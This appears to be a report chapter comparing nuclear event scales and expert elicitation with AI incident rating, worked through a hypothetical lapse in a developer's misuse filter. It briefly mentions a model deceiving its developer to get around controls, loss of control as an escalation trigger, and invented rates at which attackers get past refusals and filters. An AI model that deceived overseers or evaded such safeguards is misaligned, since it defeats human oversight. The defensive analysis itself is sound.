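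The nuclear event scale is meant to inform the press and the public. The IAEA warns against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries, or to decide on an emergency response. An NRC colour has more practical effect because it feeds into the Action Matrix.

### Rating an event that harmed nobody

The IAEA has three versions of the defence-in-depth rule. The simplest covers fuel factories, research reactors, reactors that are shut down and similar facilities.

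For an event that caused no harm, the rater first sets a ceiling on the rating. They ask how bad the accident could physically have been if every related safety measure had failed, even if the operator's own safety case never considered such an accident. A small research reactor doesn't contain enough radioactive material for an accident above Level 4, so its ceiling is Level 2. A plant that reprocesses plutonium could have a worse accident, so its ceiling is Level 3. If a site does several kinds of work, each has its own ceiling.

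The rater then counts the independent safety layers that remained. The IAEA generally expects a layer to fail about once in every hundred times it is needed, which would have counted as two credits on the NRC's old worksheets. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers unless both depend on the same support system, while two alarms that work through a single door lock count as one. Monitoring counts as a layer only if someone can act on what they see. Having plenty of time for staff to respond can also count as a layer.

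| Safety layers left | Worst accident is Level 5–7 | Worst accident is Level 3–4 | Worst accident is Level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Finally, the rater can adjust the result. They can raise the level for a shared cause of failure, an inadequate procedure or signs of a poor safety culture, but only by one in total and never past the ceiling. These factors can raise it to the ceiling only if the event was one further failure away from an accident. A single exceptionally reliable layer, such as a reactor's pressure vessel, can bring the rating down to 0. The rater may also lower it if the equipment was out of action very briefly, for example a couple of hours for something staff test monthly.

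Otherwise, this version gives no weight to the fault's duration. The version for running reactors also considers how likely the initiating event was, but duration still matters little. In one of the manual's examples, a reactor ran for an hour without any emergency power of its own. The grid supply held for that hour, but the event was rated Level 3 because losing the grid was likely, and the plant did lose it shortly afterwards. An NRC analyst calculating ΔCDF would have multiplied the extra risk by the fraction of a year the fault lasted, which makes it almost 9,000 times smaller.

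### How Fukushima went from 5 to 7

Japan changed its rating of the Fukushima accident twice within five weeks of the tsunami of 11 March 2011. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) recounts that Japanese officials rated unit 1 Level 4 on 13 March, and that France's regulator argued for Level 5 or 6 the next day. On 18 March, Japan rated units 1, 2 and 3 Level 5 and unit 4 Level 3. On 12 April, it announced a provisional Level 7.

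When officials raised Fukushima Daiichi's rating to Level 7, they were now treating the accidents at units 1, 2 and 3 as one event, although unit 4 kept its separate Level 3 rating (NucNet, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES rating increased to Level 7*). They had also re-estimated the release at 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137 (World Nuclear News, *Fukushima moved to Level 7*).

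After the Fukushima accident's rating was raised to a tentative Level 7, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan felt it had to explain that the plant was not getting worse. Its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) pointed out that radiation around the site was gradually falling. Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, thought the higher rating should have come a week or two earlier, and that the delay made people fear the accident was worsening. He also thought Level 7 might be too high.

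Japan's economy ministry (METI) estimated in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) that the Fukushima release was about a tenth of Chernobyl's. A tenfold difference should put the accidents one level apart, but INES stops at Level 7, so both have the same rating. Later in 2011, the nuclear safety expert David Smythe proposed a scale with no upper limit, based on the logarithm of the release, on which Chernobyl would score one point more than Fukushima.

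Fukushima's first ratings were probably bound to be wrong, because nobody could measure the release while the reactors were still in trouble. Officials also changed how they counted events, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the scale, because the rules let them count the same three meltdowns as three events or as one. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found in 2015 that many events had no INES rating, and that the ratings often did not match the damage.

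The United States takes part under the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), a directive approved on 6 January. NRC staff must rate every event reported to the agency's Operations Center, except medical ones, and send the IAEA a form for anything at Level 2 or above. They also report events at Level 0 or 1 that attract international interest, but only after the commissioners have had three business days to review the form. Staff usually have to propose a rating within 48 hours of deciding that they can share the report. If the consequences take longer to estimate, the NRC sends a provisional rating. The 2026 revision only updated titles, references and organisational details.

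### How AI proposals grade severity

No one seems to have published an AI scale explicitly modelled on INES. Most AI laws and proposals deal with harm that has already happened, so they resemble the first INES criterion (harm to people and the environment) more than the third (weakened defence in depth).

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not include near misses. The Act does not rank these harms, but its reporting deadlines imply a rough ranking. A company has 2 days to report an infrastructure failure, 10 days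 to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which it could have, and proposes a serious form of each. A switched-off filter would be a hazard under these definitions. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that harm has other dimensions, including how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and whether it could happen again.

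The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed a standard set of components for incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues list these as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. CSET counts near misses as incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which is based on CSET's work on classifying harm, scores ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

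*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a similar five-level scale. Its Level 4 includes up to a million deaths, financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and privacy breaches affecting more than a million people. The largest financial losses in Level 4 are 100 times the smallest, whereas neighbouring INES levels differ by a factor of about ten.

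*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead require developers to write a "national security case" for each frontier system before release and to report any event that weakens a claim in it. If a developer had claimed that its misuse filter covered every route, it would have to report the example finding even if no one had noticed the gap. This rule determines what a developer must report, but a regulator would still need a way to decide how much each report matters.

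The most detailed proposal is an eight-criterion test for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe the test and try it on ten real incidents. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
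3. Did the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor rates them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and has that harm reached Level 4 on a five-level scale?
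6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries may share?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (a warning or an offer of support) or "discard". Five of the ten incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". Criterion 3 follows the World Health Organization's rule that even a single case of smallpox must be reported. Gomez and colleagues contrast it with California's law, which, like the Illinois act, counts stolen weights only if someone is hurt. California's law does have one trigger that requires no confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

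### Two incidents from 2026

Two of the ten incidents became public in 2026. In the first, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. In the second, thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour.

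| | Moltbook | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Reported reach | 35,000 email addresses, 1.5 million tokens | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak |
| Five-level severity | 2 to 3 for harm done, 4 to 5 if someone had exploited it | 3, or 4 to 5 for all the images together |
| Eight-criterion test | Alert | Escalate |

The Moltbook results are fairly easy to defend. Little harm had occurred, but the database was open to people who might have caused much more, so Gomez and colleagues treated it as a near miss. The harm done is also well below Level 4 on the expert survey's scale, which requires a privacy breach affecting more than a million people. The 1.5 million tokens do not meet that threshold, because it is measured in people affected.

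Grok's result is much less certain. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might be Level 2 or 3 and that millions together would reach Level 4 or 5. The incident passed the severity criterion on that basis. But they also report that when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the incident did not reach Level 4 in any single category of harm. It scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those scores up.

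The available numbers aren't enough to settle it either. At the peak rate, users would have made a million images in about six days. The number of people in those images matters more, and it could be far smaller. Japan faced a similar problem when it had to decide whether to count three damaged reactors as one event.

The EU's categories don't separate the two incidents well. Both arguably infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights, one through sexual abuse and the other through loss of personal data, so both would have the same 15-day deadline. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers could apply this category reliably, because nobody has translated the legal obligations into things a developer can observe in its own data. INES would not help rate the Grok incident, since the IAEA does not intend it for security events or deliberate harm, and people made the images on purpose.

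### The filter failure on an event scale

In the example finding, the misuse filter was off for 30 days on one route and nobody is known to have used the gap.

| Scale | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious-incident categories | Not a serious incident | Actual harm |
| OECD definitions | Hazard | Actual harm |
| National-security proposal | Reportable | Whether the developer had claimed the filter covered that route |
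| Eight-criterion test | Alert or discard | Evidence that the model helped someone with a weapon |
| INES layer table, borrowed | Level 2 or 3 | How the rater counts layers |

A rater can give this finding an INES level only by ignoring the scale's exclusion for malicious acts. The worst outcome is a biological attack, which belongs in the column for the most serious accidents if the model is capable enough to help with one. Two safeguards remained, refusals and account monitoring, which gives Level 2 in that column. The missing check in the release procedure would normally be a reason to add a level, but Level 3 is reserved for events one failure short of an accident, and here both remaining safeguards would have had to fail.

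However, refusals and monitoring are weak by the IAEA's standard. With the invented failure rates, they fail together 1 time in 50, so combined they amount to less than one nuclear-grade layer. If we count them that way, the finding is Level 3.

The stricter count would also give the developer's normal operation an alarming rating. With the filter on, all three layers fail together 1 time in 1,000, which is equivalent to about one and a half of the IAEA's layers, so normal operation would rate Level 2 or 3. Nuclear plants avoid this because equipment that is degraded but still within authorised limits normally rates 0. An AI regulator would have to set such limits before it could use the table.

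A borrowed INES rating would also be the same if the filter had been off for 300 days, or had been off on every route. The auditor wouldn't have to guess whether attackers had moved to the open route, a guess that changed the calculated risk by a factor of 20, and two auditors who agreed on the layers would agree on the level. But the developer wouldn't get a better rating for finding the gap sooner.

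The result of the eight-criterion test depends more on luck. If all ten serious attempts a year had moved to the open route, the chance that one got past both remaining safeguards during those 30 days would be about 1.6%. If one did and the developer discovered it, the assessor would escalate immediately. In the other 98% of cases, the same lapse would probably end in an alert or a discard. If nobody tried to use the gap, an assessor might decide that the near-miss criterion doesn't apply because no incident was "closely averted".

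### Weaknesses without an event

An AI auditor would mostly find problems like a missing check, which exist before anything has gone wrong and may never cause harm. This is why the NRC rates the condition itself. Event scales can grade such a weakness only if their designers count its discovery as an event, as the IAEA does for degraded safety equipment.

Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework requires developers to report near misses, although there are precedents in aviation, industrial safety and finance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national policies, now scores countries partly on whether their reporting rules explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks.

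One of the discarded incidents shows how an auditor could miss oversight failures by relying on a scale built around AI-caused harm. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The assessors discarded the case because they saw AI as a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of the shooting. An auditor would treat a flag that nobody acted on as a failure of monitoring and response, whatever the user went on to do.

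Event-based reporting rules also depend on someone noticing the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The developer is usually the only party that can see a weakness before it causes harm. Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting because, they argue, developers have the least incentive to report such weaknesses.

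Some harm never takes the form of an event. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure such problems continuously and report any abnormal rise in the rate. A similar rule might help with safeguards. A developer could report whenever the share of traffic without a working filter exceeds an agreed limit, and the regulator would learn of the gap even if no attacker had found it.

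The NRC uses separate scales to rate an event and the deficiency that caused it. If a botched repair at a reactor caused a dangerous event, staff would normally propose an INES level within 48 hours of deciding that they could share the report, while the colour rating for the underlying deficiency could take most of a year. AI regulators could do the same, using a quick event level to tell the public what happened and a slower rating to judge the developer.

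## Rating by structured expert judgment

Rating a deficiency usually requires at least one number that nobody can look up, such as how many weapon-seekers moved to the route with the missing filter. A panel of managers using Appendix M would discuss that number until every member could accept the result. The most senior person or the first to speak can pull the others towards their view, and the record won't show what each member believed beforehand. In structured expert elicitation, every expert instead gets the same evidence and the same precisely worded question, and writes down a number, a range and reasons before hearing from the others. The organisers also choose the rule for combining the answers before they see any.

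### Four protocols

| Protocol | What the experts do | How the organisers get one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer privately over several rounds, with an anonymous summary of everyone's numbers and reasons in between | Take the mean or median of the last round |
| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Answer privately, discuss, then answer privately again | Average the second answers |
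| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | Answer privately, then discuss the differences with a facilitator | Ask the group to agree on what an impartial observer would conclude from the discussion |
| Cooke's classical model | Answer the real questions and some test questions whose answers the organisers know | Give more weight to experts who did well on the test questions |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. Its anonymity protects experts from pressure to defer, but a three-round study typically takes three to four months. The Sheffield framework gives a regulator a single agreed answer but brings back some of the social pressure. IDEA is a compromise between the two. Its discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

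### Cooke's weights

Roger Cooke set out the classical model in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers check this with seed questions from the same field, whose answers they know and the experts don't.

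The first score is for calibration. If *p* stands for those four expected shares and *s* for the shares observed over *N* seed questions, the mismatch is:

D = Σ s × ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*N*D. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

The second score, for information, rewards narrow intervals. For each question, the organisers take a range wide enough to hold every expert's answer, plus a margin. The score is Σ p × ln(p/r), averaged over the questions, where *r* is the share of that range that each of the expert's four intervals takes up. An expert whose 90% interval fills the middle 60% of the range, with the median at its centre, scores about 0.23. If the interval fills only the middle 10%, the score is about 1.76.

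An expert's weight is calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. The organisers then scale the weights to add up to 1. In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions and the cutoff is 0.05:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch D | 0.044 | 0.311 | 0.751 |
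| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Calibration × information | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Final weight | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but receives zero weight, because the true value fell outside them six times out of ten. Suppose the panel then has to estimate the chance that an unknown quantity exceeds a threshold, and the three experts answer 20%, 60% and 95%. The weighted average is 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 26%, compared with 58% for a plain average.

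### Do the weights help?

Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights. Robert Clemen had objected in 2008 that this kind of test favours performance weights, and that their advantage was much less clear on questions not used to set them. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, on an index that multiplies calibration by information.

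Most of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equal-weight panels but somewhat worse calibrated. For a safety rating, a range that is too narrow is probably worse than one that is too wide, so a regulator could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Weights based on few seed questions are also fragile. If one more true answer had fallen inside B's range in the example, B's calibration score could have risen from 0.10 to 0.31 and B's weight from 0.15 to 0.36. The choice between the two kinds of weight sometimes makes little difference. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a 2019 study using Cooke's method to estimate sea-level rise from melting ice sheets got much the same median for 2050 under strong warming with either kind.

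### Twelve experts on pipe breaks

The NRC has used expert estimates in its own risk models. In the 1980s it commissioned a risk study of five plants, published as NUREG-1150, in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), known as NUREG-1829, describes a smaller exercise that is closer to what an AI regulator would need. Large cooling pipes almost never break, so the NRC couldn't estimate the frequency of breaks from operating records and asked a panel of 12 experts instead.

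The panel first worked out frequencies for a few well-defined base cases. In individual interviews, the experts then estimated how much more or less likely other breaks were than these cases, giving a middle value and a range. People tend to judge a ratio to something familiar more easily than a rate of one in a million years.

The experts still disagreed, most of all about the largest breaks, where their estimates differed by orders of magnitude, so the method of averaging mattered. If three experts estimate 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, the geometric mean is 10⁻⁷, but the arithmetic mean is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ because the highest estimate dominates it. The NRC mainly used geometric means, giving every expert equal weight, and widened the ranges of experts who seemed overconfident.

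The NRC used the results to propose lighter requirements for very large pipe breaks. To allow for uncertainty, it set the dividing line at a bigger pipe size than the panel's numbers alone suggested. It later discontinued that rulemaking. The estimates also became standard inputs for large breaks in plant risk models, so some of the numbers behind an NRC colour are expert judgement. The NRC could spread the panel's cost over many plants and years, which would not be possible for a panel that met to rate a single AI finding.

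### Elicitations about AI risk

#### From a benchmark to an attack

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, ran one of the first such panels. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which cybersecurity experts considered a criminal group that attacks a large company. The experts assumed that the group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

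The experts used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes per task. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The organisers had split them into two groups, which came to disagree. The first thought that a model able to solve such exercises would help criminals a great deal, while the second thought that real attacks are too messy for the exercises to be very informative. On the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours, the first group's final answers were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the second group's were both 33%.

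Only five experts' answers to that question were used. The organisers invited twenty experts, eleven accepted, and seven were left by the end of the workshop. Murray and colleagues then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. Other experts asked how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had, which the scenario didn't specify.

SaferAI has since expanded the procedure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Their answers go into scenario-based risk models, which link the steps they estimate into a full path to harm. One risk model takes up to a month of the experts' part-time work.

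#### Forecasts of an epidemic

The largest elicitation on biological risk comes closer to the filter finding. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

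The rise of 1.2 percentage points is close to the 1% a year in the example, which assumes that with every safeguard gone there would be ten serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass harm. The example's numbers are invented and the match is a coincidence. The experts were also estimating the effect of AI models in general, while the example concerns one developer. Still, the match suggests that the 1 in 1,000 figure is not wildly more pessimistic than what specialists believe.

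According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the panel's median expert also thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Because this forecast combines the two measures, an auditor can't tell from it how much a misuse filter contributes.

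Most of the experts expected AI models to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests for the same study indicated that a model available in 2025 had already done so. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its AI progress panel was also substantially underestimating progress. A panel that rates a finding should therefore get measured results on what the affected model can do.

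*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also used a three-round Delphi process, in which 272 experts rated 24 broad types of risk. Their ratings may help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, but they are too general to grade one developer's lapse.

### Language models as panellists

Because experts are scarce and slow, researchers have tried using language models to play their part. SaferAI had one model give estimates as five different cybersecurity specialists, then averaged the results. These estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and agreed closely with those of one of the two human groups in the pilot.

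Lorenz and Fritz ran the fullest test. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had a simulated panel predict it from the other scores and descriptions of the agents. With two frontier models as panellists, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions became nearly worthless, so the panels were evidently relying on prior information about the agents.

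They also gave simulated panels the questions from the SaferAI pilot. The two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the higher human group by 5.0 points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8.

Three of their results should worry an auditor:

- The ranges that simulated experts gave contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.
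- Simulated panels strayed furthest from human ones on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, such as how many criminals would attack and how often. The example finding depends on a count of that kind.
- The personas mattered less than the model behind them. After a round of feedback, different personas on the same model differed by 0.5 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five.

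Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since an AI estimator is the same kind of system as the one whose risk it estimates. The problem would be especially bad if the developer's own model rated the developer's lapse. They add that policymakers may distrust a machine's estimate even if it is as accurate as a person's.

Simulated experts look more useful for testing questions before people answer them. In one replication, a briefing listed the share of ransomware victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000). The question was about the amount, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. With a human panel, the organisers would have had to bring everyone back.

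### A panel for the missing filter

For the example finding, the auditor could use IDEA with ten people in two groups of five, since larger groups tend to leave some members unheard. Four would break AI safeguards for a living, three would be biosecurity specialists, two would have studied how terrorists and criminals look for help, and one would be a generalist forecaster. None should work for the developer or a direct competitor. The developer's engineers would present evidence and answer questions but not give estimates.

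As in the pipe-break panel, the auditor would ask experts to estimate a ratio. It is the number of serious attempts they would expect to get past every safeguard in 30 days like these, divided by the number they would expect in 30 ordinary days. The briefing would define a serious attempt and include the sign-up rules for the open route, the requests the repaired filter flagged, and test results for refusals and monitoring. With the example's failure rates, the ratio is about 2 if attempts followed ordinary traffic and 20 if everyone moved to the open route. It could be higher if the gap attracted new people.

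Using the invented baseline of 10⁻⁵ per year, the added risk is 30/365 × 10⁻⁵ × (ratio − 1). The NRC's bands then translate into these limits:

| Expected ratio | Colour |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.2 | Green |
| 2.2 to 13 | White |
| 13 to 123 | Yellow |
| Above 123 | Red |

The baseline remains the weakest part. An auditor who didn't trust it could instead express the lapse in days of normal operation. At a ratio of 20, the 30-day lapse added as much risk as 570 such days, whatever the normal risk is. A regulator would then need to decide how many extra days make a finding white or yellow, and a developer with a poor filter would still be rated too leniently.

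The rule for combining the experts' answers could decide the colour. Suppose the threshold for the three experts in the worked example is a ratio of 13, the line between white and yellow. With equal weights, the panel's combined probability of yellow or worse is 58%. With Cooke's weights, it is only 26%, so the middle estimate is white if the panel also thinks a ratio above 2.2 is likely. The auditor should announce the rule in advance and publish the results under both rules.

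If the regulator had already recruited the panel, the work might take six weeks: two to prepare the briefing and test the wording, one for training and seed questions, one for first answers, one for discussion and second answers, and one for the analysis and write-up. That would fit within the NRC's 255-day target for a final colour. If the regulator had to start from scratch, recruitment and security checks could take longer than the elicitation. A standing panel could also rate several findings with one set of seed questions.

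### Weak points and partial remedies

#### Few independent experts

People who understand both AI safeguards and biological weapons are rare, and some of them have worked for or been paid by the developers. Generalist forecasters can take some of the places on a panel, but Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether they can judge highly technical steps. Splitting the question so that each specialist answers only the part they know would help, but experts may then imagine different scenarios for different parts. A risk modeller commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* says this happens even with very narrow questions.

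#### No good seed questions

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for elicitation with calibration. Cooke's method calibrates experts on questions with known answers, which need to be close to the question being estimated. Nobody knows how many weapon-seekers have ever changed routes, but the developer knows some related facts that the experts don't, such as what share of paid testers beat an earlier filter within a day, or how many customers opened a new account after staff closed their old one. Questions about these facts would test whether an expert understands how people get around safeguards. They would be a weaker test of whether the expert understands terrorists, who may behave quite differently from paid testers.

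An easier check is to insert deliberate errors into the briefing. SaferAI gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and he objected to all three. Because there was only one reviewer, the result shows little more than that the check is feasible.

#### Shared blind spots

Experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of these experts won't cancel the mistakes out. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts is as good as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and even a very large panel would be no better than two. The underestimates of AI progress are probably a shared error. A regulator can reduce the problem by choosing people from different professions and by keeping the two discussion groups apart until the end. In the SaferAI pilot, a single group might have settled on one view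 and hidden how much the answer depended on that view.

#### Classified knowledge

The people best placed to estimate how often anyone seeks a biological weapon may work for intelligence agencies and be unable to explain their estimates. The regulator could form a small subgroup with security clearance and publish its estimate separately from the open panel's. The secrecy would matter little if both estimates led to the same colour, but if they differed, the developer would face a harsher rating based on evidence it could not see.

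## Scenario-based risk models for frontier AI

A panel of experts can estimate how many times more attackers got through while a filter was off. To turn that ratio into a rating, the auditor also needs the normal risk, which is a guess in the example finding. A scenario-based risk model is one way to estimate it. An analyst writes out one path from an AI capability to a harm, puts a number on each step and combines the numbers, as in an event tree for a reactor. SaferAI, the non-profit that ran the hacking panel, has published one of the first full sets of such models, all about cyberattacks.

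### Six steps to an estimate

Murray and colleagues started by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They narrowed 560 possible combinations to nine by dropping unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favouring types of attack that have been common in the past. In one of the nine, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

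The next step is to split the scenario into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues divide the chance of success into several stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the stages, each estimated given that the earlier ones succeeded. An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If there are two independent ways in, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Dividing an attack into finer stages makes each stage easier to match to a test of an AI model, but it also makes it more likely that experts have different attacks in mind.

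The analyst then estimates each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using police, industry and press data. This is the baseline. (It differs from the NRC's baseline, which is the plant with every safeguard working.) For the fourth step, the analyst needs a measurable sign of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues use Cybench, as in the hacking panel, and a second set of hacking tasks called BountyBench. In the fifth, experts estimate each factor again, assuming that attackers have an AI model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. An invented ransomware scenario shows the result:

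| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The difference, here $40 million a year, is the uplift from AI. Because the factors multiply, an analyst can work out each one's share of the rise by comparing the logarithms of the ratios by which they increased. The higher chance of success accounts for 43% of the rise (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 3).

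The last step is a simulation, because experts give ranges rather than single numbers. A computer draws one value for each factor from a distribution fitted to an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. Multiplying the most likely values instead would usually give too low an answer. For quantities such as the number of groups, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the range runs from 10 to 90 and the most likely value is 20, the mean is 30. With three independent factors of that shape, the product of the most likely values would be less than a third of the true mean.

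### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compares the baseline with the best AI models of October 2025 and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 models raised the expected damage in seven scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The hypothetical model raised risk further in most scenarios, and it may be the better guide to late 2026 now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models Critical for hacking. None of the four factors drove the increase across all the scenarios.

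The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI lowered the modelled risk. Human experts had worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and a language model had supplied the estimates for the other eight. The language model's written explanation was that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But it also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and that alone lowers the average. If the most likely value stays at 20 but the range narrows from 10–90 to 15–25, the mean falls from 30 to 20. Part of the apparent reduction in risk is therefore probably an artefact of the narrower ranges.

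Uncertainty is large even where humans and the language model answered the same questions. In the small-company scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. Their probability estimates agreed within 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. A minority of very bad outcomes also skewed the human results so much that their average lay above the middle half of the simulated values. The spread of results grew with AI capability in almost every scenario.

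An NRC colour band spans a factor of ten, so the choice of estimator alone could move a finding by a whole colour. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help set priorities. They also left out defenders' reactions and assumed that each stage either succeeds or fails completely.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

The SaferAI models are simplified Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from each node to those it directly influences. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

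Suppose that one in ten people who seek help with a weapon is skilled at getting around AI safeguards. Arrows run from that node, the attacker's skill, to two others: whether the person gets past the model's refusals and whether they get past the misuse filter. The numbers are invented:

| | Skilled attacker | Other attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers | 10% | 90% |
| Gets past refusals | 55% | 5% |
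| Gets past the filter when it is on | 41% | 1% |

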